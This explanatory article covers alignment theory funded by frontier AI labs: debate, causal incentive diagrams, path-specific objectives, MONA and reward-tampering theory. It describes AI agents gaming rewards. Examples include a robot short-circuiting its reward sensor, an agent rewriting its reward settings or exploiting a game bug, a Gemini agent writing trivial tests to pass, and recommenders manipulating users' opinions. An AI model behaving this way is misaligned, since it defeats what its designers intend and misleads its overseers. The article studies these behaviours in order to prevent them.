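# Theory-heavy alignment research funded by frontier AI labs

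## What counts as theory, and how a lab pays for it

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Much of the work happens inside frontier labs, companies whose AI models are among the most capable. Google DeepMind (DeepMind before 2023), OpenAI and Anthropic all have alignment teams. These teams mostly run experiments, in which they change part of a model's training and measure how its behaviour shifts. The companies have also paid for definitions, theorems and proofs, some about agents far more capable than any that existed at the time. It is not obvious why they did, or what it means for a company to pay for a theorem.

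The labs' publications lean towards experiment. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that the three companies published between January 2022 and July 2024. They placed 39% under better use of human feedback and 24% under mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network's internal parts compute. "Safety by design", the category that includes formal proofs about a system's behaviour, had two papers. This probably undercounts theory, though no plausible re-sorting would make theory a large share. Each paper went into its single best-fitting category, and debate, a method with a good deal of mathematics behind it, was counted under human feedback.

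Hiring also suggests that the labs favor empirical work. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a job advertisement, describes the work as building and running machine learning experiments, requires all interviews to be in Python, and calls AI research "an empirical science". OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes a team that develops scalable methods for honesty and instruction-following and puts the promising ones into deployed models. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), by yams, Jones and colleagues, draws on 31 interviews across the field and concludes that the labs' safety teams most want "Iterators", its word for strong empiricists. The labs' listed needs do not include "Connectors", who link theory to experiment. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind ask that researchers be fairly skilled engineers,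 though candidates may use coding agents. However, Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Alignment*, an undated advertisement, invites "empirical, conceptual, or theoretical research".

### Where the line falls

Theory-heavy work is research whose main result is a definition, theorem, proof or formal protocol, even if experiments accompany it. Many papers contain both mathematics and data, so the test is which one supports the main claim.

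*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) narrowly counts as theory. It proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. It also reported what it called an initial experiment, in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and left most of the testing to future work. The paper established a protocol and a theorem about which questions the protocol can settle, and neither depends on the experiment.

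An experiment on reward-seeking by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, falls just outside theory. Reward-seeking means choosing actions by reasoning about what the grader will reward rather than what the task or user requires. The idea is precise enough that the researchers could have defined it formally and proved things about it, but they built a measurement instead. They took versions of a model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run and used invented documents to teach each version that its grader liked one thing and some other authority, such as users or the law, liked another. They then tracked whom the model preferred to please as training went on. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the procedure on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. This narrows the original finding but does not refute it, because the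 original experiment used a different model. Replication could not narrow a theorem in this way, so a critic would have to find an error in the proof or, far more often, argue that its assumptions do not describe real systems.

### Four forms of support

The simplest way for a lab to fund theory is to employ the theorist. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses when an agent gains by interfering with its own reward. All four authors listed DeepMind as an employer, and two also listed the Australian National University. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) had five authors. Four listed DeepMind, but Ryan Carey, who shared first authorship, was at Oxford. Salaries are a serious expense. Anthropic, for example, advertises $315,000 to $340,000 a year, before equity, for its alignment role.

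A lab can pay a theorist to work there as a visitor for a limited period while a university keeps their permanent job open. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, worked at OpenAI under this arrangement from 2022 to 2024.

Labs also give staff time to papers that outsiders lead, which costs little and leaves little record. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which introduces a formal framework for how training changes a model's traits, has four authors from Apollo and one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research. Staff time also goes to mentoring. Shah (2025) reported in *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* that around ten members of his team had supervised some 50 outside researchers over the previous year, producing about 25 papers. He did not say how many of those were theoretical.

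Finally, a lab can fund people it does not employ. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. The fund's topics include computational complexity and cryptography, and OpenAI presented the grant partly as support for research where labs have no particular advantage. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), the fund holds over £27 million and supports about 60 projects. Granted AI, a website about grants, lists Anthropic among the first backers.

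Counts of lab research tend to include only work that labs fund through salaries and visiting posts. Delaney and colleagues included a paper only if it appeared on a company's website or its first author listed a company affiliation. Those criteria would normally exclude a grant-funded proof by a university mathematician, as well as a paper on which a lab employee was the fifth author.

### What a company's name on a paper shows

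A reader can learn from an affiliation line who employed an author, but not whether managers at DeepMind or OpenAI assigned someone to prove a theorem.

People at the labs describe a looser arrangement. Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, wrote that the team generally does not assign people to topics. A researcher picks a project, persuades him that it has a decent chance of making AI safer, and finds enough collaborators to keep it moving. Shah guessed that his own views drive about half of the team's priorities, but called the number completely made up. Farquhar and Shah wrote in July 2026 that the basic facts about how the team thinks about research were mostly unchanged. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was asked in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025) how he decides what to have one unusual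 employee work on. He answered, "I very rarely get to have anybody work on anything." This offhand reply in a live interview is weak evidence on its own, but it fits Shah's more detailed account.

Shah said that he is more likely to suggest working with outside collaborators when someone wants to do important work that neither feeds into Google DeepMind's practice nor uses a lab's special advantages. Google DeepMind's name on a paper with outside collaborators may therefore mean that the project was outside the team's priorities. Apollo Research said explicitly that the agenda behind its framework was that of its own authors, and not necessarily of their co-authors or the co-authors' institutions. OpenAI's grant to The Alignment Project shows support for a portfolio rather than for any particular theorem in it, since OpenAI said that its money does not influence how the project selects work.

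A lab's name on a paper is good evidence that the lab paid part of the cost, but weak evidence that anyone senior asked for the result. The accounts of researchers' freedom date from 2025 and 2026. DeepMind's early safety theory is up to a decade older, and the team may have worked differently then.

### Reinforcement learning in one small example

Most of DeepMind's theorems concern reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of:

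- a set of states that the world can be in;
- a set of actions;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action;
- a reward function, which scores each step;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes, which in the simplest case is the state itself.

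Take a warehouse robot whose battery is either charged or low. It can carry boxes or recharge.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charged | Carry | 10 | Charged or low, each with probability ½ |
| Charged | Recharge | 0 | Charged |
| Low | Carry | 1 | Low |
| Low | Recharge | 0 | Charged |

Let the discount factor be ½. The value V of a state, under a given policy, is the reward the robot expects now plus half the value of wherever it ends up. Suppose the robot carries when charged and recharges when low. Then:

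V(low) = 0 + ½ × V(charged)

V(charged) = 10 + ½ × [½ × V(charged) + ½ × V(low)]

Substituting the first line into the second gives V(charged) = 10 + 0.375 × V(charged), so V(charged) is 16 and V(low) is 8. If the robot always carries instead, it earns 1 at every step with a low battery, so V(low) is 2 and V(charged) is 14. Recharging when low is better from both states, and it is the optimal policy, meaning that no other policy has a higher value from either state.

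Recharging earns no reward, so the optimal policy includes it only because of the states it leads to. The preference for keeping the battery charged follows from the rewards and transitions together, without anyone writing it into the reward function. It also depends on the discount factor. Lowering that factor to 0.1 makes carrying the better choice for a robot with a low battery, with a return of 1.11 compared with 1.06 for recharging.

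DeepMind's safety theorists were interested in actions of this kind, which an agent values only as means, because the means might be something its designers would hate, such as influencing a user's opinions to make the user's clicks easier to predict. With one robot and four rows of numbers, anyone can calculate the optimal policy and check it for such actions, but a theorem has to cover cases in which nobody knows the numbers. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision and ask whether the pattern of causes and effects alone allows an incentive, whatever the numbers are.

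### Weak verifiers and strong provers

The theory of debate draws on computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of its input, n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n². When n is 100, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, too many for any existing computer. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve.

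NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof, called a witness, that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. One example is whether a van can visit 100 given towns in under 2,000 kilometres. Finding such a route may be very hard, but anyone can check a proposed route by adding up the distances.

PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. Running time is not limited, and the algorithm can reuse its memory. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting all the primes of up to n binary digits. There are 2ⁿ numbers to test, but a machine can test them one at a time and keep only a running total. NP lies inside PSPACE because a machine can likewise try every possible witness in turn, erasing each before trying the next.

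Both classes can also be described in terms of a *prover*, which has unlimited computing power but isn't trusted, and a *verifier*, which is honest but limited to polynomial time. For an NP problem, the prover supplies a witness and the verifier checks it. The prover doesn't have to be honest, because the verifier's addition would expose a false route. However, the verifier can only check a witness it has time to read. Suppose a prover claims that the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on turns. The full proof would have to give a good answer to every possible reply at every turn, forming an exponentially large tree that the verifier couldn't read in polynomial time.

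The problem becomes manageable if a second prover denies the claim and the two provers play a single game. If the claim is true and the first prover plays perfectly, the first prover wins, and the verifier only has to check that the moves are legal and count the score. The claim has the form "there is a move x₀ such that for every reply x₁ there is a move x₂ …", ending in a condition that the verifier can check. Every problem in PSPACE can be stated in this form with a polynomial number of alternating moves.

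Irving and colleagues likened a person supervising a very capable AI system to a weak verifier facing a strong prover. The setup resembles NP if the person can only approve or reject a finished answer, and PSPACE if two systems argue opposite sides. They called these arguments "analogies only". A human judge is not an algorithm with known properties, and PSPACE results assume perfect play, which training may never produce. In the mathematical model, the judge does not even need to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that checking a number of places in the transcript proportional to the logarithm of n is enough for every problem that efficient debate can decide.

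### Nine cases

Frontier labs have supported at least nine bodies of theory-heavy alignment work.

| Case | Lab | Years | Form of support | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal incentive analysis | DeepMind | 2019–2021 | Salaried staff, with university co-authors | Graphical tests for whether an agent could gain by knowing or controlling a variable |
| Reward tampering | DeepMind | 2019–2021 | Salaried staff | Conditions under which tampering with reward pays, and designs that remove the motive |
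| Interruption and corrigibility | DeepMind | From 2016 | Salaried staff, with outside co-authors | A definition of safe interruptibility, with proofs about which learning algorithms satisfy it |
| Agents and world models | Google DeepMind | 2024–2025 | Salaried staff | Proofs that sufficiently general agents must have learned a model of their environment |
| Debate | OpenAI | 2018 | Salaried staff | With optimal play and a polynomial-time judge, debate settles any problem in PSPACE |
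| Efficient debate protocols | Google DeepMind | From 2023 | Salaried staff | Protocols in which an honest debater can win with limited computing power |
| Theoretical computer scientists | OpenAI | From 2022 | Visiting post | A statistical watermark for text that a model writes |
| Grants to outside theorists | OpenAI, Anthropic | 2025–2026 | Grants | No single theorem; a share of a fund of over £27 million for some 60 projects |
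| What reinforcement learning selects for | OpenAI, Anthropic | 2026 | Staff time on a paper led by Apollo Research | A formal account of the training pressures that make a trait more or less common |

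## Causal incentive analysis at DeepMind

Causal incentive analysis is a way to work out what an AI agent could gain by knowing or influencing something, given only a diagram of what affects what. Tom Everitt and others at DeepMind began publishing work on it in 2019. The method is for designers who know the structure of a problem but not the numbers. The makers of a news feed, for example, know that posts can change people's opinions and that opinions affect clicks, but they probably don't know how large these effects are.

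### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram (CID) has three types of node. A decision node, usually a square, stands for a choice the agent makes. A utility node, usually a diamond, stands for a quantity the agent tries to maximise. Chance nodes stand for everything else of interest. Arrows into a decision, called information links, show what the agent knows when it chooses. Any other arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. The arrows may not form a loop.

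Everitt and colleagues illustrate the method with a content recommender that earns utility from clicks. Suppose it picks either a balanced or a partisan feed for each user, after consulting a profile of the user's opinions. The diagram has six arrows:

- original opinion → profile
- profile → feed
- original opinion → influenced opinion
- feed → influenced opinion
- feed → clicks
- influenced opinion → clicks

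The feed is the decision and clicks are the utility. To turn the diagram into a full model, an analyst gives every node except the decision a rule that sets its value from the nodes pointing to it and some independent randomness. The decision gets its rule when the agent adopts a policy, and an optimal policy maximises expected utility.

Many different models fit one diagram. Here is one, with made-up numbers. Half of the users start out moderate and half partisan, and the profile is always right. A balanced feed leaves opinions alone. A partisan feed turns a moderate user partisan with probability ¾ and has no effect on the opinions of partisans. Out of ten posts, the user clicks on this many on average:

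| | User is moderate when clicking | User is partisan when clicking |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced feed | 5 | 3 |
| Partisan feed | 2 | 8 |

Partisans give the partisan feed 8 clicks and the balanced feed 3. Moderates give the balanced feed 5 clicks and the partisan feed ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 2 = 6.5. Moderates dislike partisan posts, but the partisan feed gets more clicks from them because it turns most of them into people who like such posts. The optimal policy therefore shows everyone the partisan feed, for an average of 7.25 clicks.

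### Four kinds of incentive

A variable has value of information if the agent could reach a higher expected utility by learning it before deciding. In the model above, the profile has no value of information because the best recommender ignores it. If a partisan feed converted only a quarter of moderates, it would get 3.5 clicks from the average moderate, and the recommender would do best by matching the feed to the user, for an average of 6.5 clicks. Without the profile, its best option would be to show everyone the partisan feed, for an average of 5.75 clicks, so the profile's value of information would be 0.75 clicks per user.

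Both models have the same diagram, so no test on the diagram could tell them apart. The criteria in *Agent Incentives* show whether a diagram *admits* an incentive, meaning that at least one model that fits the diagram has that incentive.

The criterion for value of information depends on whether information can travel from the variable to the utility. Information can travel against the arrows, as when wet ground is evidence of rain. What the agent already knows can open or close a path. Knowing B closes the paths A → B → C and A ← B → C. The path A → B ← C is closed until the agent learns B or something that B affects. For instance, a burglary and an earthquake may be unrelated, but once an alarm has gone off, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely. Two nodes are *d-connected* if an open path joins them. A diagram admits value of information for X if X is d-connected to a utility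 node that the decision can affect, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. The criterion applies only to variables that the decision does not affect, because the agent would have to learn them before choosing.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that uses a step count to recommend how many calories to eat. An estimate of walking distance computed only from the step count has no value of information, because the system already knows the step count, which blocks the path in the diagram. The user's actual physical activity does have value of information, although the system cannot measure it.

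A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy would make a different decision in some situation if the variable changed. To test for one, researchers delete the information links from observations that have no value of information, since an optimal policy can ignore them. The diagram admits a response incentive if a directed path, one that follows the arrows, still leads from the variable to the decision.

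Everitt and colleagues apply this to fairness with a hypothetical university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, the school affects grades, and gender affects neither. The predictor therefore has no incentive to respond to gender, which it receives, but it does have an incentive to respond to race, which it doesn't receive, because race affects the school. They prove that a response incentive on a sensitive attribute such as race exists exactly when all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair, meaning that changing the attribute would change some decisions. Withholding the high school removes the incentive, but race would then have value of information, so a predictor that gained access to it some other way would use it.

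A variable has value of control if the agent could do better by setting the variable itself. The criterion is that a directed path leads from the variable to a utility node, again after deleting the useless links. This definition is too broad for many purposes. In the recommender diagram, it includes the user's original opinion, which the recommender cannot change. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) noted in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that, on this definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it has no way of doing so.

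The instrumental control incentive fixes this by covering only what the agent can influence. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain it by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable X, and the other affects the world in every other way. X has an instrumental control incentive if the copy that works through X makes a difference to utility. More formally, let X_d be the value that X would take if the decision were d. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, there is a situation and an alternative decision d such that

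E[utility with X set to X_d] ≠ E[utility],

where everything apart from X and its effects still follows the policy's actual decision.

For a moderate user in the original model, the optimal recommender shows the partisan feed, which gets an expected 6.5 clicks. If the user saw the partisan feed but had the opinion they would have had after a balanced one, they would still be moderate and would click twice. Because the number of clicks changes, there is an instrumental control incentive on the influenced opinion. The partisan feed gets 1.5 more clicks than the balanced one because it loses 3 from moderates' dislike of partisan posts but gains 4.5 by changing their opinions.

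The diagram shows the same result without the arithmetic. The criterion requires a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X or ends at it. The path feed → influenced opinion → clicks meets this criterion.

| Incentive | What the diagram must contain | Nodes in the recommender diagram that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | An open path between X and a utility node downstream of the decision | Original opinion, profile |
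| Response incentive | X ⇢ decision, after deleting useless links | Original opinion, profile |
| Value of control | X ⇢ utility, after deleting useless links | All except the feed |
| Instrumental control incentive | Decision ⇢ X ⇢ utility | Influenced opinion, clicks |

### Why the control criterion holds

All four criteria are *sound*, meaning that if a diagram fails the criterion, no model that fits the diagram has the incentive, and *complete*, meaning that if a diagram passes, at least one such model does. A criterion with both properties can be improved only by using information that is not in the diagram. Other researchers had already shown that the criterion for value of information was sound, and Everitt and colleagues gave what they believe is the first correct proof that it is complete.

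The proof of the control criterion is short. For soundness, suppose that no directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Then either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect utility. In the first case, X_d is the value X had anyway, so setting X to X_d changes nothing. In the second, setting X to X_d may change X but cannot change utility.

To prove completeness, suppose there is such a path. Then there is a model in which the decision is 0 or 1, each later node on the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is always 0. Utility equals the decision in this model, so the only optimal policy chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1. If X instead takes the value it would have if the decision were 0, each node after X copies the 0 and utility is 0. The two utilities differ, so X has an instrumental control incentive.

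A missing path guarantees that the incentive is absent, but a path shows only that it is possible, because the model built to prove completeness is artificial. Even an actual instrumental control incentive does not imply manipulation. When the partisan feed converts only a quarter of moderates, the best recommender gives moderates the balanced feed and gets 5 clicks. If their opinions changed as though they had seen the partisan feed, they would click 4.5 times on average. Because these numbers differ, the incentive exists by definition, even though the optimal policy does not change moderates' opinions.

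### Removing the incentive

*Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding the recommender for the clicks a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, instead of for real clicks. The recommender would then gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. The predictions have to reflect the original preferences, because a model trained on people whose opinions had already shifted would bring the incentive back.

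In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turned this into a general method. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political opinions are an example, since few people would trust a company to specify which opinions are best. Their method removes the agent's incentive to influence opinions, without specifying a reward for them.

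To do this, a designer chooses a default action and works out how the delicate variables would behave under it. The agent's score for any other action is the utility it would get if it took that action while the delicate variables behaved as they would under the default. This amounts to deleting every path in the diagram from the decision to the delicate variables. An agent that is optimal for the new objective therefore has no instrumental control incentive on those variables, by the control criterion.

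In the example, the balanced feed can serve as the default. It leaves opinions unchanged, so the new objective scores each feed by how the user would respond with their original opinion. For a moderate, the balanced feed scores 5 and the partisan feed 2. For a partisan, the scores are 3 and 8. The recommender now gives each user the feed they already prefer and stops converting moderates. Removing the incentive lowers average clicks from 7.25 to 6.5.

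The agent still adapts to delicate variables when they change for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues show this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns a reward of 1. A short route earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. A standard agent pushes the person in, while an agent with the path-specific objective takes the long route. But if a random action makes the second agent push the person in by accident, it then takes the short route. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases. The example also shows how narrow the guarantee is, because the objective gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the river.

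They also tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific objectives reduced the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The objectives caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time.

### Influence without an incentive

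The remaining drift points to what is probably the approach's most serious gap, which is that an agent can systematically change something it has no incentive to change. If moderates in the worked example clicked on 6 partisan posts out of 10 instead of 2, the path-specific objective would favour the partisan feed for them by 6 to 5, and three-quarters of them would become partisan as a side effect. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised a problem of this kind in 2021, arguing that an agent may systematically influence a variable that carries information about its utility, even if it has no control incentive on that variable.

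Everitt and his co-authors accepted the point in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, listing it among the limitations they planned to study. Farquhar and colleagues stated explicitly that removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They said that proving stability was an open challenge and that several earlier proposals had implicitly depended on stability.

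Ryan Carey, who co-authored most of this work, later defined an *impact incentive*, which also covers side effects. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) proves that a diagram admits an impact incentive on a variable whenever the decision can affect both that variable and some utility node. If an agent has any influence over its utility, this criterion excludes almost nothing the agent can affect. A designer could instead penalise changes to the variable, but Carey points out that the agent would then have an incentive to control the variable to prevent it from changing. A recommender with such a penalty might try to stop users from changing their minds for unrelated reasons.

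### Drawing the right diagram

The results also depend on a correct diagram. Everitt and colleagues replied that drawing one is easier for AI systems than for most causal problems, because many of the arrows follow from design choices. An engineer who writes the objective, for example, knows what it depends on. Knowing the design helps less with the parts of the diagram that describe people.

Analysts who agree on all the facts about a system can still draw different causal diagrams of it and so reach different conclusions about its incentives. Carey credits Paul Christiano with an example involving Q-learning, a method in which a system learns to estimate the future reward of each action and then picks the action with the highest estimate. One analyst might treat the whole system as an agent that maximises reward. The next state of the world then lies on a path from the action to the reward,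 so it has a control incentive. Another might treat only the final step, choosing the action, as the agent, with the estimate as its utility. The estimate depends only on the current state and the action, so the next state is not on the path and has no control incentive. The system is the same in both cases and could do the same harm. Carey suggests that a more basic account of which variables count as decisions could reduce the problem, but says that existing attempts still depend on modelling choices.

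To use a path-specific objective, a designer needs more than a diagram. In the example, the designer has to know how a user who saw the partisan feed would have clicked with the opinion they would have had after the balanced feed. An experimenter cannot show one person both feeds and combine the results. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments cannot identify these effects beyond a single time step, although a simulator can compute them. Carey cites 2022 work in which Micah Carroll and colleagues used additional assumptions to infer hypothetical clicks of this kind from gradual changes in users' behaviour.

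The soundness proof for control incentives does not depend on the assumption of optimal decisions. If no path runs from the decision through X to utility, no policy can affect utility through X. The guarantee for response incentives is weaker. When the grade predictor has no incentive to use gender, soundness guarantees only that some optimal policy ignores it. Training may find a different policy, and a badly trained predictor might use gender anyway.

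The criteria also don't measure how strong an incentive is, so a recommender that could gain 4.5 clicks by changing someone's opinion looks the same in the diagram as one that could gain a thousandth of a click. The 2021 criteria cover only a single decision. Analysts can extend them by treating a whole policy as one decision or by holding all the other decisions fixed, but Everitt and colleagues point out that the first approach hides which action an incentive belongs to and the second doesn't account for how other agents may adapt.

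### Language models

Few people had applied the theory by 2024, and Carey says one reason is that a large language model does not come with a causal diagram of its world. To use a path-specific objective on a recommender, designers need either the system's own causal model of how it manipulates users or good evidence of how preferences change naturally. Most leading systems do not use explicit causal models, and user data can be expensive.

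The theorists' most ambitious reply is that a sufficiently robust agent must have learned a causal model. Jonathan Richens and Everitt later proved a formal version of this claim. Carey is sympathetic but doubts that the reply solves the practical problem. Real systems are not robust to every possible change, and any causal knowledge they have may be spread over millions of weights, where designers cannot easily read it.

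A simpler approach is to diagram how a language model is trained, which its developers know even if they don't know the model's picture of the world. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) did this at Google DeepMind in *MONA*, to address multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent uses early actions to set up an undeserved reward later. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be in future. What happens afterwards does not affect the action's score.

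In the diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, paths run from the current action through every later state and reward. In the diagram for MONA, the current action's utility excludes rewards from later steps, so those paths do not lead to it. The control criterion implies that an ordinary agent has control incentives over all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has them only over the current state, reward and approval. A MONA agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action.

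Farquhar and colleagues tested this on agents built from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. One agent wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. It scored highly in training but badly on better, unseen tests. The MONA agent appeared worse in training but did much better on the unseen tests.

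This is the clearest use of the control criterion on a language model, but the theory's contribution was modest. The team explained in ordinary language why short-sighted training should help, then formalised the explanation with the diagram. The team's theorem covers only the incentives that reinforcement learning creates, and a model might cheat for reasons it picked up elsewhere in training. The team also advised against using MONA on the systems that existed then, because it can prevent an agent from learning good strategies that its overseers do not understand. Carey mentions one other line of work on language models, by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, who devised a behavioural version of the control incentive. None of these research experiments involves a deployed product.

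### Who supported the work

The project began as work by DeepMind staff. The first paper, dated September 2019, lists Everitt, Pedro Ortega, Elizabeth Barnes and Shane Legg under DeepMind's name. Legg, one of the company's founders, also co-authored a second 2019 paper on the diagrams, the 2020 paper with Carey, and *Agent Incentives*. His four papers in three years are much better evidence of senior interest than an affiliation line. They show that he thought the subject worth his own time, though not that DeepMind made it a company priority.

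Carey recalls discussing causal models with Everitt in 2019 at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. According to the institute, the two founded the Causal Incentives Working Group in late 2020, with other members from Oxford and the University of Toronto. The work also had funding from outside DeepMind. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, paid for Carey's doctorate. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, and Canada's science research council supported *Agent Incentives*. The paper on path-specific objectives acknowledges support from DeepMind and several other funders.

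The group soon spread beyond its founding institutions. Slides from a 2023 tutorial, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, list 13 members. Slides from May 2024 for Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* also list 13, two of them new. Of the members listed in 2024, only Everitt and Richens worked at Google DeepMind. Four were at Oxford, two at Imperial College London, and the rest at five other universities in Europe and the United States.

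The Causal Incentives Working Group's website lists 20 papers, which extend the diagrams to games, deception, shutdown and reward tampering. It also links to PyCID, a free software package that checks the graphical criteria. In April 2025 the site listed no members and its newest paper was from 2024, but it still invited researchers to contact Everitt about joining meetings. In June 2025 Carey and colleagues revised their 2020 paper, adding impact incentives to the title. Legg and Everitt were still among the authors.

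## Reward tampering theory at DeepMind

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines what an agent can learn when its rewards may be wrong. It uses the example of a cleaning robot that learns that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the highest possible reward. A robot that judges by reward alone would rate the shower as the best place in the house. The paper came out two years before DeepMind's first work on causal influence diagrams. It led to research on reward tampering, in which an agent gains reward by changing the process that produces it instead of doing the intended task.

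### Learning from corrupted rewards

The 2017 paper adds a corruption function to the standard Markov decision process. Every state s has a true reward between 0 and 1, which reflects what the designers want. The agent sees only

observed reward(s) = C_s(true reward(s)),

where C_s is the corruption in that state. In most of the house C_s changes nothing, but in the shower it turns any true reward into 1. The same function can describe a software bug, a badly chosen score or an agent that has hijacked its own reward channel. An agent's *regret* is the gap between the true reward it collects and what the best policy would collect with full knowledge of the environment.

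The first theorem is that no agent can guarantee low regret if any corruption is possible. Every environment has a mirror image, in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. An agent cannot tell the two apart, so it behaves identically in both. Suppose it acts for 100 steps, and in the original environment let M be the highest total true reward that any policy could collect, m the lowest, and G the total this agent collects. Its regret there is M − G. In the mirror image it collects 100 − G and the best policy collects 100 − m, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is half of that or more. Since M − m is the regret of the worst possible policy in either environment, no agent can guarantee less than half that regret in both.

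This is not very surprising, because unlimited corruption breaks any link between observed and true reward. In a later, more informative theorem, Everitt and colleagues assumed that only a few states are corrupt, that high true rewards are common and that the agent can stay in any state. They considered an agent that treats observed reward purely as evidence about true reward, a design some researchers had thought would be safe. In some environments with 100 risky states, at most two of them corrupt, its regret still approaches 0.99 per step. The agent goes to the state whose observed reward is the best evidence of a high true reward, but that state may be corrupt.

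The paper's main remedy is *decoupled* feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state's reward from other states. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot gets information about the shower's reward only while it is in the shower. With decoupled feedback, it could also check by asking someone in the kitchen. Suppose at most q states are corrupt. The agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, so that accurate reports outnumber corrupt ones. Careful human evaluations in a secure lab could plausibly meet this condition. Observing a person's actions often would not, because the person's choices reveal only the value of states within easy reach.

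When such cross-checking is impossible, the paper suggests *quantilisation*, an idea from Jessica Taylor. The agent picks a state at random from those whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of going to the one with the highest. If good states are common and only 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent's regret is at most about 0.06 per step.

The team tested quantilisation on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, each goal tile was worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. With one goal tile, a Q-learning agent averaged an observed reward of 0.923 but a true reward of 0.009. Quantilising agents averaged true rewards of 0.05 to 0.38 with one goal tile and 0.67 to 0.77 with four. The lowest, 0.05, came from the threshold that the theory recommends. The theory's guarantee did not apply because most tiles on this grid give very little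 reward, but the same is probably true of most states in many real tasks.

### Tampering with the reward function

The 2017 model treats every source of error alike. In their later paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues looked only at errors that the agent causes, and used causal influence diagrams to find out when the agent has a reason to cause them. They separated tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. An agent tampers with the function if it changes the program that computes reward, or the human feedback that trains that program. In some versions of Super Mario, for example, a particular sequence of moves triggers a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code, and a capable agent could use this bug to rewrite its score. An agent tampers with the inputs if it leaves the program unchanged but gives it false information, like a self-driving car that makes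 its GPS receiver report that it has arrived.

Their running example is a grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there and no rocks. At each step the agent receives

reward = D × (diamonds in the goal area) + R × (rocks in the goal area).

By mistake, D starts at −1 and R at +1, so the agent earns reward for rocks. If it walks over the tile where the user stands, the user corrects the settings to D = +1 and R = −1. Two other tiles flip D and R whenever the agent steps on them. In a simplified version with one diamond and one rock, the agent's reward per step is:

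| Settings | Diamond in goal | Rock in goal | Both in goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (D = −1, R = +1) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrected by the user (D = +1, R = −1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Tampered (D = +1, R = +1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

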